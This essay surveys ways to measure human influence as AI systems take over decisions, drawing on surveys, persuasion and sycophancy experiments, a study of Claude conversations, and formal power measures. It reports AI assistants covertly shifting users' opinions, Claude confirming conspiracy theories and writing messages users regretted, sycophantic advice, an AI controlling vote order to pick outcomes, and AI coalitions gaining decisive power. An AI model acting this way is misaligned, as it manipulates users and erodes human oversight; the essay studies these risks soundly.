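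The winner effect was still visible in 2025. Chamberlin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Nation Veering off Course*, surveyed 7,215 American adults between May and October that year and asked, among other things, whether their say in government had grown or shrunk since Trump's re-election. Trump voters reported more political influence than people who had voted for Kamala Harris, for another candidate or not at all. The whole sample averaged 3.84 across three such questions, on a scale where 4 means no change. People's views of their own political influence correlated so closely (0.85) with their views of how well the government was meeting its obligations to the public that Chamberlin and colleagues had to analyse the two separately. Many respondents may have been reporting what they thought of the administration in answer to both kinds of question.

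A national average partly cancels out the winner effect, since gains among the winning side's supporters offset losses among the other side's. The effect also can't explain why American efficacy more than halved between 2000 and 2024, when each party held the presidency for about half the time.

### Are these questions closer to collective influence?

The efficacy questions come closer to measuring collective influence than the freedom item does, because they are about shared decisions. People can be happy with their jobs and homes and still say that the government ignores them, as millions of Americans evidently do. Similarly, people in Hong Kong lowered their ratings of their legislature before their ratings of their way of life.

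Questions about political say cover only the state, but gradual disempowerment could also happen in the economy and in culture. If companies run by AI came to decide what people could buy, where they could work and what they watched, a citizen might still truthfully report that politicians listened to her. The answers can be wrong even about the state, as in El Salvador, where people's views of government accountability improved while the president's allies took over congress and the courts.

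The American series also has little room left to fall. An average of 22 means that most people already lean towards agreeing that they have no say. It reached that level before AI systems had taken over much of the work of government, so another low reading in 2030 would be likely even if they still hadn't. A sharp fall in a country where most people still feel heard would be more informative, if it lasted through a change of government.

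### A man whose AI system does what he asks

Martin, a retired bus driver, has an AI system that reliably carries out his requests. It has talked his landlord out of a rent increase, moved a hospital appointment and got a parking fine cancelled. A researcher asks him to rate one statement from each part of Levenson's questionnaire and then one about political efficacy.

| Statement | Likely answer | What he has in mind |
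|---|---|---|
| "When I make plans, I am almost certain to make them work" (internal) | +3 | Nearly everything he asks for gets done |
| "To a great extent my life is controlled by accidental happenings" (chance) | −2 | The system catches late bills and cancelled trains |
| "I feel like what happens in my life is mostly determined by powerful people" (powerful others) | −2 | No landlord or official has got the better of him lately |
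| "People like me don't have any say about what the government does" (efficacy) | Disagree if his party is in office, otherwise agree | The last election |

If he answers −2 to all eight powerful-others statements, he scores 8 out of 48, which is very low. The score describes his private life fairly. He has a lot of influence over his own affairs by the counterfactual test, because if he had asked for different things, he would have got different things.

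Martin's score leaves out the company that runs the system. Suppose the company quietly stops the system from arguing with landlords who are also the company's customers. Martin's rent is settled for the year, so he has no reason to ask and doesn't find out. The company now has the final say over part of his life, but he would still put −2 next to the statement about powerful people.

Researchers could replace "powerful people" with "AI systems", but Martin might then agree with the statement because an AI system arranges most of what happens to him. His answer would be a false alarm, since the system does this at his request. Someone whose system ignored their requests and followed its own plan might give the same answer. A better statement would be "If I asked for something that didn't suit the company, I would still get it", though Martin could only guess at the answer until he had tried.

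The efficacy question could mislead in a different way. Martin hears that the council may close his library and asks the system to object. That afternoon, the council's own AI system sends a courteous reply that addresses each of his points. Several hundred of his neighbours write in and get equally good replies. If the researcher returned that week, Martin might well disagree that people like him have no say, even if his party had lost the last election. Nobody has ever answered him so promptly or in such detail, and he can't tell whether any number of letters would have kept the library open.

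He will notice, though, when the library closes. The system can find him another landlord but not another council, so he is more likely to be refused something in public life than in his private affairs. After a few closures he might begin to agree that he has no say, while still telling Gallup that he is satisfied with his freedom to choose what he does with his life.

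## How do people rate their own control when an AI shapes the decision?

Martin could not tell whether any number of letters would have saved his library, but experimenters can often answer that kind of question. They can record a person's choice before and after an AI system gives advice, or compare people who got advice with people who didn't, and then ask people how much the advice affected them.

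*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used a simple version of this method. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed about 33% of their answers when the system's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% when it matched.

People can change their answers after hearing an AI's advice without losing influence. They still make the choice, and good advice may help them get what they want. But the experiment measures how much difference the AI made, so researchers can check people's own accounts against that measurement.

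### Controls that do nothing

People can feel in control of things they can't affect. The psychologist Ellen Langer called this the illusion of control and published a series of experiments on it in 1975. In one, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Those who had picked their own ticket later wanted almost nine dollars, on average, to sell it, while those who had been assigned one wanted about two dollars, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that gamblers also bet more when they start the bet themselves.

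In 2018, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested settings that were supposed to adjust a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that controls can make users feel more powerful even when they don't change what the system does.

People can also feel less control than they have. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* found that people have no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they give a computer. They may still work out, on reflection, that they were responsible. Survey answers probably depend more on reflection than on instinct, so their accuracy is limited by what people know about how the system works.

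### Influence that people don't notice

A writing assistant can change its users' opinions as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

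Two later experiments, with 2,582 people in total, also asked what the writers had noticed. Those who saw biased suggestions moved towards the AI's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Most of them thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Warning participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

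This is strong evidence that people can fail to notice an AI's influence on them. But the half-point shift is an average, so it doesn't show which people were wrong. Some of those who denied any influence may not have shifted at all.

Online shoppers seem to make a milder version of the same mistake. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, and again after reading each of two other sources, a set of four customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. The researchers had edited real summaries to make them clearly positive or negative. They counted each change in a rating as the influence of whatever the person had just read.

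The AI summary had more influence than the reviews in 27–28% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%. If their rankings show which source they thought had moved them more, they were right about two thirds of the time. The rankings may not show that, because a shopper can reasonably call the reviews more helpful even if the summary, which she read first, changed her rating more. Wang and colleagues also hadn't planned this comparison. Their planned analysis showed that the summaries had much more effect when people read them before the reviews, and online shops often put them first.

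### Whose moral judgement is it?

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could also change moral judgements. In the study, 165 people answered 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group answered without outside influence. Another joined a video call with six people who were secretly working for the researchers and all gave the same answer. The other two groups heard a recorded robotic voice that they believed was an AI system. The voice gave one group only an answer, and gave the other an answer with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the voice or the six people chose an answer that most participants would normally reject.

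The researchers scored conformity by how far people's answers were from a set of reference answers, with lower scores meaning more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. By this measure, the AI that gave reasons changed people's answers almost as much as six people did. The difference between those two conditions was not statistically significant, but with only about 40 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

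The score is confusing. Venerina and colleagues write that the reference answers came from the group that had no outside influence. If so, a low score should mean independence, and their conclusion would be backwards. Their reading makes sense only if the reference was the answer participants had just heard, so these figures should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

Another result doesn't depend on the score. Participants said each answer aloud and then entered one privately on a form. In the group with the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard an AI give reasons. Many people evidently knew they were giving in to the human majority, and went back to their own view in private. People who followed the AI's reasoning rarely gave a different answer in private. They may have been persuaded, but they also had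 less reason to pretend, since few people worry about disagreeing with a recorded voice. The figure was also low (0.8%) for the AI that gave only answers, which seems to have persuaded hardly anyone.

In interviews afterwards, some people who had heard the AI's reasons still called the decision their own. "I felt that the authorship was mine", one said, but admitted there had been "something of a hint". The researchers offer these interviews as illustrations and did not analyse them systematically.

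This participant may well have been right that the decision was hers, since we normally think of a decision as ours even when a friend's good argument led us to it. She would have been wrong only if she had also said that the AI made no difference. In a 2023 study by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, which Venerina and colleagues discuss, participants tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated how much it had affected them. People can therefore answer "Was this your decision?" correctly and still be wrong when asked "Would you have decided the same way without the AI?"

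### Approval and regret

Experiments like these last less than an afternoon and have few consequences. *Who's in Charge?* instead analysed 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. An AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work. A stronger model then rated the rest for the risk that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. More than 95% of the ratings checked were within one level of human raters' scores on a four-level scale.

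Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

A risk of distortion doesn't always lead to harm. A doctor controls which drugs a patient can get and much of what she believes about her health, but a good doctor uses that power for her benefit. The researchers therefore also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had taken on a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. Most still held the belief. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted against their own values. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude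 wrote, and regretted it at once because it didn't sound like them.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What Claude might distort | Example | Approval when there was a moderate or severe risk | Approval when there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
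| Beliefs | It confirms that the user's family is spying on them | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | It declares that the user's partner is toxic | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | It writes a break-up message that the user sends unchanged | Above average | Well below average |

The low approval in the last column is partly due to how the researchers found the cases. They could seldom see a user's real values, so they often had to rely on expressions of regret to tell that someone had acted against those values. People who regret what they did will give fewer thumbs-ups. Someone who sent an equally uncharacteristic message and never thought about it again would not appear in that group.

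False beliefs are more informative because the researchers could identify them from what people said and did, even when nobody expressed regret. These users were arguably worse off than before, but they still approved of the conversation. The natural explanation is that approval falls when people notice a loss, and people don't know that their false beliefs are false. If the same is true of surveys, someone who has lost influence without noticing will give the same answer as someone who has kept it.

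However, a thumbs-up is very different from a survey answer because it rates a conversation and doesn't directly measure control. Most users never give one, and some who do may give it before they see the consequences. The researchers also couldn't tell how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

People sometimes approve of AI-assisted text even when they know it distorts how others see them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted thought the writers were more opinionated and more competent when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of these false impressions, but they preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. Asking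 only whether they liked the text would have missed these objections, which the writers were able to express.

Approval can also be a response to real help. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which ranged from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the decision with an AI system. The system was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI.

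The conversations made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. They also made people more confident in their decisions, and on those questions the added confidence was at least partly justified. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the system even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. So high approval doesn't prove that an AI is flattering or misleading anyone.

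*Who's in Charge?* examined whether training chatbots on ratings could make the problem worse. It tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies so that developers can train a chatbot to give the ones people prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. In this test, selecting replies this way did not make Claude much more or much less likely to take over.

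### People who feel less in control

People notice some of the control they hand over to an AI. Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, asked 12 Japanese adults to answer formal emails in three ways. In the first, participants wrote the reply themselves. In the second, they wrote instructions and an AI system drafted the reply. In the third, the system read the incoming email and asked them short questions, such as whether they would accept a role on a committee. They could answer by clicking "yes" or "no", and the system then drafted the reply. Participants could edit every draft before sending it.

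Participants worked fastest and were most satisfied with the question-based method, but it also gave them the weakest sense of having written the reply and of controlling what it said. A researcher who asked only about satisfaction would have missed this. That is one reason to prefer the World Values Survey question, which asks about control, to the Gallup freedom item, which asks about satisfaction.

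The participants may not have lost any actual control, though. They could accept or refuse the committee role and change any word of the draft. They also typed less than when they wrote their own instructions, so their ratings may have reflected how little work they had done. The emails came from other people's inboxes, and the replies had no consequences for the participants. The experiment, which had only 12 participants, shows that people can feel a loss of control when an AI takes over visible work, but not how often they do or whether the feeling lasts.

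In another experiment, people correctly sensed that an AI had influenced them. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three drug companies as investments, discuss them with an AI system and rank them again. The system argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tailored its arguments to their age, circumstances and values. Tailoring raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. The participants who received tailored arguments also reported being influenced more, with an average rating of 5.20 compared with 4.46 for the others.

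They did not rate the AI as any more trustworthy, intelligent or likeable than the other participants did. When asked directly, people could report the AI's influence, at least on average, but nobody could have inferred it from how much they liked the AI.

People can also overestimate an AI's effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to donate money after talking to an AI system, another person or nobody. They found the AI more convincing and more sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. If a survey asked such people whether AI had shaped their decisions, some might say yes when it had not.

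### Capable in private, powerless in public

All these studies are about single decisions or conversations. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports how people said chatbots had affected their lives as a whole. In 2025, the researchers studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of whom used a chatbot every day. Participants recorded short video diaries, and interviewers visited them at home or at work for about two hours. Google funded the research and employed several of the researchers.

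Most participants felt more able to shape their own lives. Angela, an American with several jobs and little support from family or friends, credited a chatbot with helping her to leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Rhonda, who owns a small business, felt that AI had helped her escape a religious cult. She kept using a chatbot even after it promised her a presentation for investors and then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting, so that she had to make it herself. Other participants also felt that what they had gained outweighed the mistakes.

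The gains were largest among people whose lives were unpredictable. Isaac, a young man in Singapore who had always felt in charge of his life, noticed no change. If this pattern holds in the wider population, AI could raise perceived-control scores most among people with little security or power.

Far fewer people felt more able to deal with large systems and institutions, and those who did had mostly learned to navigate them. Koh, a parent in Singapore, used AI to learn about autism services and could then judge whether a clinician was any good. This helped Koh's family, but it doesn't change which services the government provides. Participants generally did not feel that AI helped them shape the job market, the government or the technology itself. Elsa, an actor and writer in Germany, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

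The interviews can't show that AI caused this powerlessness, because nobody interviewed the participants before they started using AI, and Elsa couldn't have stopped the spread of smartphones either. The researchers also didn't check whether the personal gains were real or report how many people felt each way. They deliberately chose heavy users, who would probably have stopped using chatbots if they had felt no benefit.

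Other evidence suggests that insecure people may lose confidence instead. *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (Fu, Antone and colleagues, 2025) reports on 462 people who wrote with AI. Those with jobs shifted towards an internal locus of control, while unemployed people tended to feel less agency. This is hard to reconcile with Angela's experience, although someone who has chosen to rely on a chatbot for months may react differently from someone who uses one in a study. The shift may also be temporary. Long-term unemployment had no significant effect on locus of control among Australians, so a short spell of writing with AI seems unlikely to change it permanently.

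### When felt and actual control part

A person's sense of control seems to depend largely on how much of the work she does and whether she gets a result she didn't want. Her actual control depends on what would have happened if she had wanted something else. The two usually go together, as they do for someone driving a car. An AI system that does the work while following her wishes can weaken her sense of control without reducing her actual control. A system that leaves the work to her but changes what she knows or wants can reduce her actual control without weakening her sense of it.

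Suppose a woman looking for a flat can use either of two AI systems. The first shows her every flat on the market and writes all her messages to landlords. The second lets her write her own messages but hides any flat whose owner hasn't paid the AI company. With the first system she might feel hardly involved, like the people answering emails, although she can still choose any flat she can afford. With the second she would probably feel fully in charge, because she compares the flats, writes the messages and makes the choice, and she can't tell that any flats are missing.

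This suggests that questions about control will be most sensitive to AI when people first give up familiar tasks, which may be harmless, and least sensitive when a system narrows their options in ways they may not notice. Direct questions about influence may work better, as they did for the people ranking investments. But those people had made their own choice before they heard the AI's arguments, so they could compare their final answer with it, which people who consult an AI before forming an opinion can't do.

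### From one person's choice to a whole society

These studies mostly measure whether an AI changed what people wanted or believed. Human influence depends on whether outcomes follow from what people want, and none of the studies shows that a society has lost influence over what happens to it.

Suppose a town votes on whether to build its bypass to the north or the south, and everyone drafts their letters and posts with the same writing assistant, which slightly favours the north. Support for the southern route falls from 52% to 48%, and the council builds to the north. The residents still decided, because the road would have gone south if most of them had wanted it there. But the company behind the assistant also had influence, because it could have produced the other result by changing a setting. Newspaper owners have long had some of this power, and one swayed vote would not show that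 the residents had lost their influence.

If several assistants pushed people in different directions, their effects might cancel out, but if they all pushed the same way, a small shift could decide a close vote. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's views moved closer together after they talked to the same AI system. Where there was a right answer, this was partly because they had learned something. Views on taste or morality can't be checked against a right answer in the same way, so it is harder to tell whether people were better informed or had just heard the same opinion.

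A society could also lose influence without an AI changing anyone's mind. In accounts of gradual disempowerment, companies and governments stop depending on people's work and taxes, which could affect even people who have never used a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* suggests one way the personal and social losses might be connected. Teams of people and AI systems could outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams had stopped acting on their own values, important work would gradually stop reflecting human values too. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the researchers examined each conversation separately and could not observe what anyone did at work.

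Their definition of empowerment also leaves out most of what a person can change. They count someone as empowered if he sees his situation accurately and acts on his own values, and they accept that a prisoner can do both. A whole population could meet that standard and still have no say in how it is governed.

The risks the researchers measured became more common during 2025 among the conversations that users rated. People might have been handing more of their judgement to Claude, they might have become more willing to discuss personal problems with it, or different people might have started leaving ratings. The researchers could not tell which. Even a clear rise would show only that more people were relying on a chatbot's judgement, not whether their employers, councils and governments had become less responsive to what they wanted.

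## How can influence be defined precisely enough to measure?

In a small model with known rules, anyone can work out what would have happened if people had wanted something else, and express their influence as a number that doesn't depend on how they feel. Nobody can rerun a real city's politics to make the same comparison for its residents and council.

### Voting power

Suppose a city's planning committee has three human members, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and two AI agents, and decides by majority. The Banzhaf measure of a member's power is the share of all combinations of the other members' votes in which that member's vote changes the result. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, published it in 1965, but according to *Voting in the European Union*, the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose had already defined and applied it in 1946.

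The other four members can vote yes or no in 16 ways (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Ana's vote decides the outcome only if they split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16. Her voting power is therefore 6/16, or 0.375, and so is everyone else's. In a committee of N members, a member's voting power is η/2^(N−1), where η is the number of combinations of the other members' votes in which that member's vote is decisive.

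Now suppose the two agents always vote alike, perhaps because they are copies of the same model. They act as one member with two votes. The pair decides the result whenever the three humans disagree among themselves, which happens in 6 of the 8 ways they can vote, so its power is 0.75. Ana's vote now matters only when Ben and Chloe both oppose the pair, in 2 combinations out of 8, so her power is 0.25. Her power has fallen by a third, although she still has one vote in five and the voting rule is the same.

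The agents can have this effect without agreeing every time. If they agree in a share p of votes, each human's power is 0.5 − p/4. For example, if they agree in 90% of votes, each human's power is 0.275. If they always disagreed, their votes would cancel out, and each human's power would be 0.5, the same as on a committee of three people.

Ana might not notice the loss. Penrose showed that if the others vote at random, a member's chance of being on the winning side is (1 + her voting power)/2. Ana would win about 69% of votes while the agents were independent and 62.5% once they voted alike. With no power, she would still win 50% by luck. If she also tended to agree with the agents, she might win more often than before despite having less power. She could then truthfully tell an interviewer that the committee usually gets things right.

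*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) connects the measure to freedom by counting the outcomes a person can choose between, given everyone else's votes. A decisive member has two outcomes and any other member has one. Ana therefore has an average of 1.375 outcomes when the agents vote independently and 1.25 when they vote alike.

The main weakness is that Banzhaf treated every combination of votes as equally likely, as *Voting Power* (2012) points out. Real committee members don't vote at random, and if all five nearly always want the same thing, their votes will hardly ever be close. A measure based on how often each member is actually decisive would then give them very little power, even though the committee does what they want and would do something else if they all changed their minds.

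*Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extends the measure to members who lean one way or vote as a team. Zwillinger asks, for example, how much more united US Senate Republicans would have had to be in 2013 to match the Democrats' power to end a debate. Answering such questions for the planning committee would take a record of past votes, and the record could mislead. Two agents might have agreed all year because they are copies of each other, or because the year's decisions were easy.

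If Ana and Ben responded by agreeing to vote together, the agents' power would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 and Chloe's would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, though Ana and Ben would each have to give up voting as they pleased. So power depends on what members do as well as on the rules. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, made the related point that the power rules give people is useful for predicting their behaviour, but not sufficient.

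### Decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research institute, count groups instead of votes. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On the planning committee, any four members are a decisive coalition, but only groups of three are minimal.

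Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. While all five members vote independently, any three of them form a minimal coalition, so there are ten. One consists of the three humans, six have two humans and one agent, and three have one human and both agents. Each member belongs to six of the ten.

Once the two agents vote alike, only four minimal coalitions remain: the pair with Ana, the pair with Ben, the pair with Chloe, and the three humans together. The pair belongs to three of these, and each human belongs to two. The smallest coalition now needs two independent decisions, the pair's and one human's, instead of three.

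In the model, people can lose agency in three ways: fewer humans take part in decisions, AI systems gain decision rights of their own, or AI systems control which options people get to decide on. If the city replaced Chloe with a third agent that voted with the other two, people would lose agency in the first two ways at once, and the agents would win every vote.

The third route, agenda control, needs no votes. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle, because people don't know about the options an AI system has excluded. But an AI system can control the result even without excluding any options. Suppose the committee's only members, Ana, Ben and Chloe, rank three plans for a bypass as follows.

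| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | South | Tunnel |
| Ben | South | Tunnel | North |
| Chloe | Tunnel | North | South |

Two of the three voters prefer the northern road to the southern road, two prefer the southern road to the tunnel, and two prefer the tunnel to the northern road. An AI system that only sets the order of the votes can therefore make any of the plans win. To make the northern road win, it starts with a vote between the southern road and the tunnel. The southern road wins that vote, then loses to the northern road. To make the tunnel win, it starts with the two roads, and to make the southern road win, it starts with the northern road and the tunnel.

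Each human has a voting power of 0.5 throughout, and every minimal coalition consists of two humans. Neither measure would show that the AI system had chosen the road, unless researchers also treated the order of the votes as a decision and asked who was decisive in it.

Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If that coalition consists of AI systems, Boudreaux expects people to find this hard to reverse, because the systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be costly. He and Moon therefore recommend that organisations check whether they could still restore human decision-making, and that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for matters such as military operations and critical infrastructure.

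A single minimal coalition isn't always a bad sign. If the planning committee required a unanimous vote, its only minimal coalition would be all five members, and each human could veto any proposal. Interpreting the number of minimal coalitions therefore requires knowing who belongs to them.

Membership can also be a misleading measure of influence. If Ana starts voting as the two agents recommend every time, the three of them have a majority, and Ben and Chloe can't change any result.

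| Committee | Power of each human who votes independently | Power of the agents | Minimal coalitions | Independent decisions needed in the smallest coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five vote independently | 0.375 | 0.375 each | 10 | 3 |
| The two agents vote alike | 0.25 | 0.75 together | 4 | 2 |
| The agents vote alike and Ana follows them | 0 | 1 together, with Ana's vote | 1 | 1 |

The one remaining coalition still includes a human, so a city that required at least one human in every decisive coalition would have met its own standard. The main weakness of the coalition metrics is that someone first has to find out who is really making up their own mind, and people often underestimate how far an AI system has influenced them.

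### Empowerment in bits

Most of what people do to get what they want isn't voting. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, studied a measure called empowerment that can be applied to any kind of action. They designed it for organisms and robots, and argued that sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person are all valuable for a similar reason, which is that they increase the options available. Empowerment is the most information that a person's actions can carry into later states of the world, as far as the person can perceive those states:

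E = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the action, S is the later state, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. The difference, I(A; S), is called mutual information and is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Empowerment is the highest value of I(A; S) across every possible p(a). It therefore describes what people could do, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) emphasise in *Empowerment* that it doesn't show whether they do it.

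For example, a drinks machine might have four buttons that give coffee, tea, soup and water. If a customer presses a button at random, the four drinks are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the drink is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If all four buttons give coffee, there is no uncertainty to remove, and her empowerment is 0 even if she wanted coffee. This fits the counterfactual definition of influence, because she would have got coffee whatever she had wanted.

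A third machine might ignore the buttons and dispense one of the four drinks at random. The drink would vary from press to press, but knowing which button she had pressed would not help predict it, so her influence would be 2 − 2 = 0 bits. When chance plays no part, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different results a person can bring about.

Empowerment's main weakness is that it counts all results equally, including those nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) illustrates this with a person who might have any one of four goals and has three moves to reach it. An AI assistant can give her either of two interfaces.

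The first interface is a board with seven switches, none of which affects any of her goals. At each move she can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so she has eight options. Three moves allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, so her empowerment is log₂ 512, or 9 bits. The second interface lets her reach any one of her four goals at any of the three moves, or do nothing, which allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant built to maximise her empowerment would give her the switches. Similarly, a council could let residents choose the colour of every park bench but not whether to close the library.

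Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors compare empowerment with a measure based on attainment, which Heitzig and a colleague developed earlier. For each goal a person might have, this measure takes the probability that she would reach it if she tried. That probability is 1 for all four goals with the helpful interface and 0 for all four with the switches.

They also show how to separate success from luck. Let P be the share of people who get what they want, and C the share who would get it if results had nothing to do with their wishes. When all the wishes are equally common, the results carry at least this much information about what people wanted, in bits:

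P log₂(P/C) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − C))

Suppose customers at the first drinks machine want each of the four drinks equally often, and the machine gives them the right one 90% of the time. A drink served without regard to their wishes would be right 25% of the time, so the formula gives about 1.37 bits. Customers at the coffee-only machine have ten equally common wishes, such as something hot or something with caffeine, and coffee satisfies nine of them. This machine also satisfies 90% of wishes, but it serves coffee whatever people want, so P and C are both 0.9 and the formula gives 0. The two machines would get the same score in a satisfaction survey.

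The formula measures how much results depend on people's wishes, but not whether the results fulfil those wishes. If an interface swapped two goals, so that everyone who wanted one reliably got the other, it could score as high as an interface that worked. Researchers would have to check that people get what they want more often than chance would predict. They would also need to know what people had wanted, which is harder to record than what they got.

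### POWER and the unlabelled remote control

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built goals into their measure from the start. They wanted to know whether highly capable AI systems would tend to seek power, and defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, which they write as POWER, is an average over many possible goals of how well someone could do by pursuing each one perfectly:

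POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the person's present situation and R is a goal, written as a reward for being in each situation. V(s) is the highest total reward the person could collect for that goal from now on, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s) because nobody controls where they start, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

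Suppose a person can press one of four buttons, each leading to a different permanent result, and each result is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to her. The best of four such results is worth 0.8 on average, so her POWER is 0.8. If all the buttons lead to the same result, her POWER is 0.5, the average value of a single result. Unlike empowerment, POWER doesn't fall to zero when her choice makes no difference, because the result can still be worth something to her. To measure influence with POWER, researchers would have to subtract the value she could expect if her choice made no difference.

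POWER also depends heavily on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even a dead end has the highest possible POWER if the only goal considered is to be there. Someone who has learned to want only coffee would therefore have maximum POWER in front of a machine that serves nothing else. To avoid repeating the problem of adaptive preferences, researchers would have to average over goals people might have had as well as their current ones. Choosing those goals requires a judgement about what people could reasonably want, which the formula can't provide.

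*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, raises a different objection to both measures. It describes an AI system that gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. She could in principle do almost anything with it, so she has enormous empowerment and POWER, but she has no idea how to get what she wants.

The formulas miss this because empowerment depends only on what the buttons do, and POWER assumes that she presses the best one. Turner and colleagues noticed a version of this problem. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket could have picked the winning one, but it would be odd to say that they had the power to win. They solve it by replacing the best possible plan for each goal with the best plan the person knows about. The table applies this correction to a remote control with four buttons.

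| Remote control | Empowerment | POWER, uncorrected | POWER, given what she knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four results, correct labels | 2 bits | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Four results, no labels | 2 bits | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Four results, every label wrong, and she trusts them | 2 bits | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| One result, whichever button she presses | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without labels she does no better than if the buttons all did the same thing. With wrong labels she does worse, because she always misses the result she likes best. She could learn what the buttons do by trying them, which would be fine for a remote control that runs the lights but less wise if some buttons did things she couldn't undo.

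The correction answers the objection but makes POWER harder to measure. Researchers can work out uncorrected POWER from the buttons alone, but for the corrected version they also need to find out what the person knows. Surveys could help with that, provided they tested people's knowledge of what their options do instead of asking how satisfied they were.

### Whose influence, and over which decisions?

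Each of these measures requires someone to decide whose influence to count. Ana, Ben and Chloe each lost a third of their voting power when the agents began to vote alike. But if all three want the same thing, they still win every vote. Human influence over the committee therefore fell if it means the influence of each person, but stayed the same if it means the influence of all three together.

Other people may also have gained influence. If the company that supplies the agents can tell them how to vote, the 0.75 belongs to the company's managers, and the city's residents have still lost influence, but to those managers.

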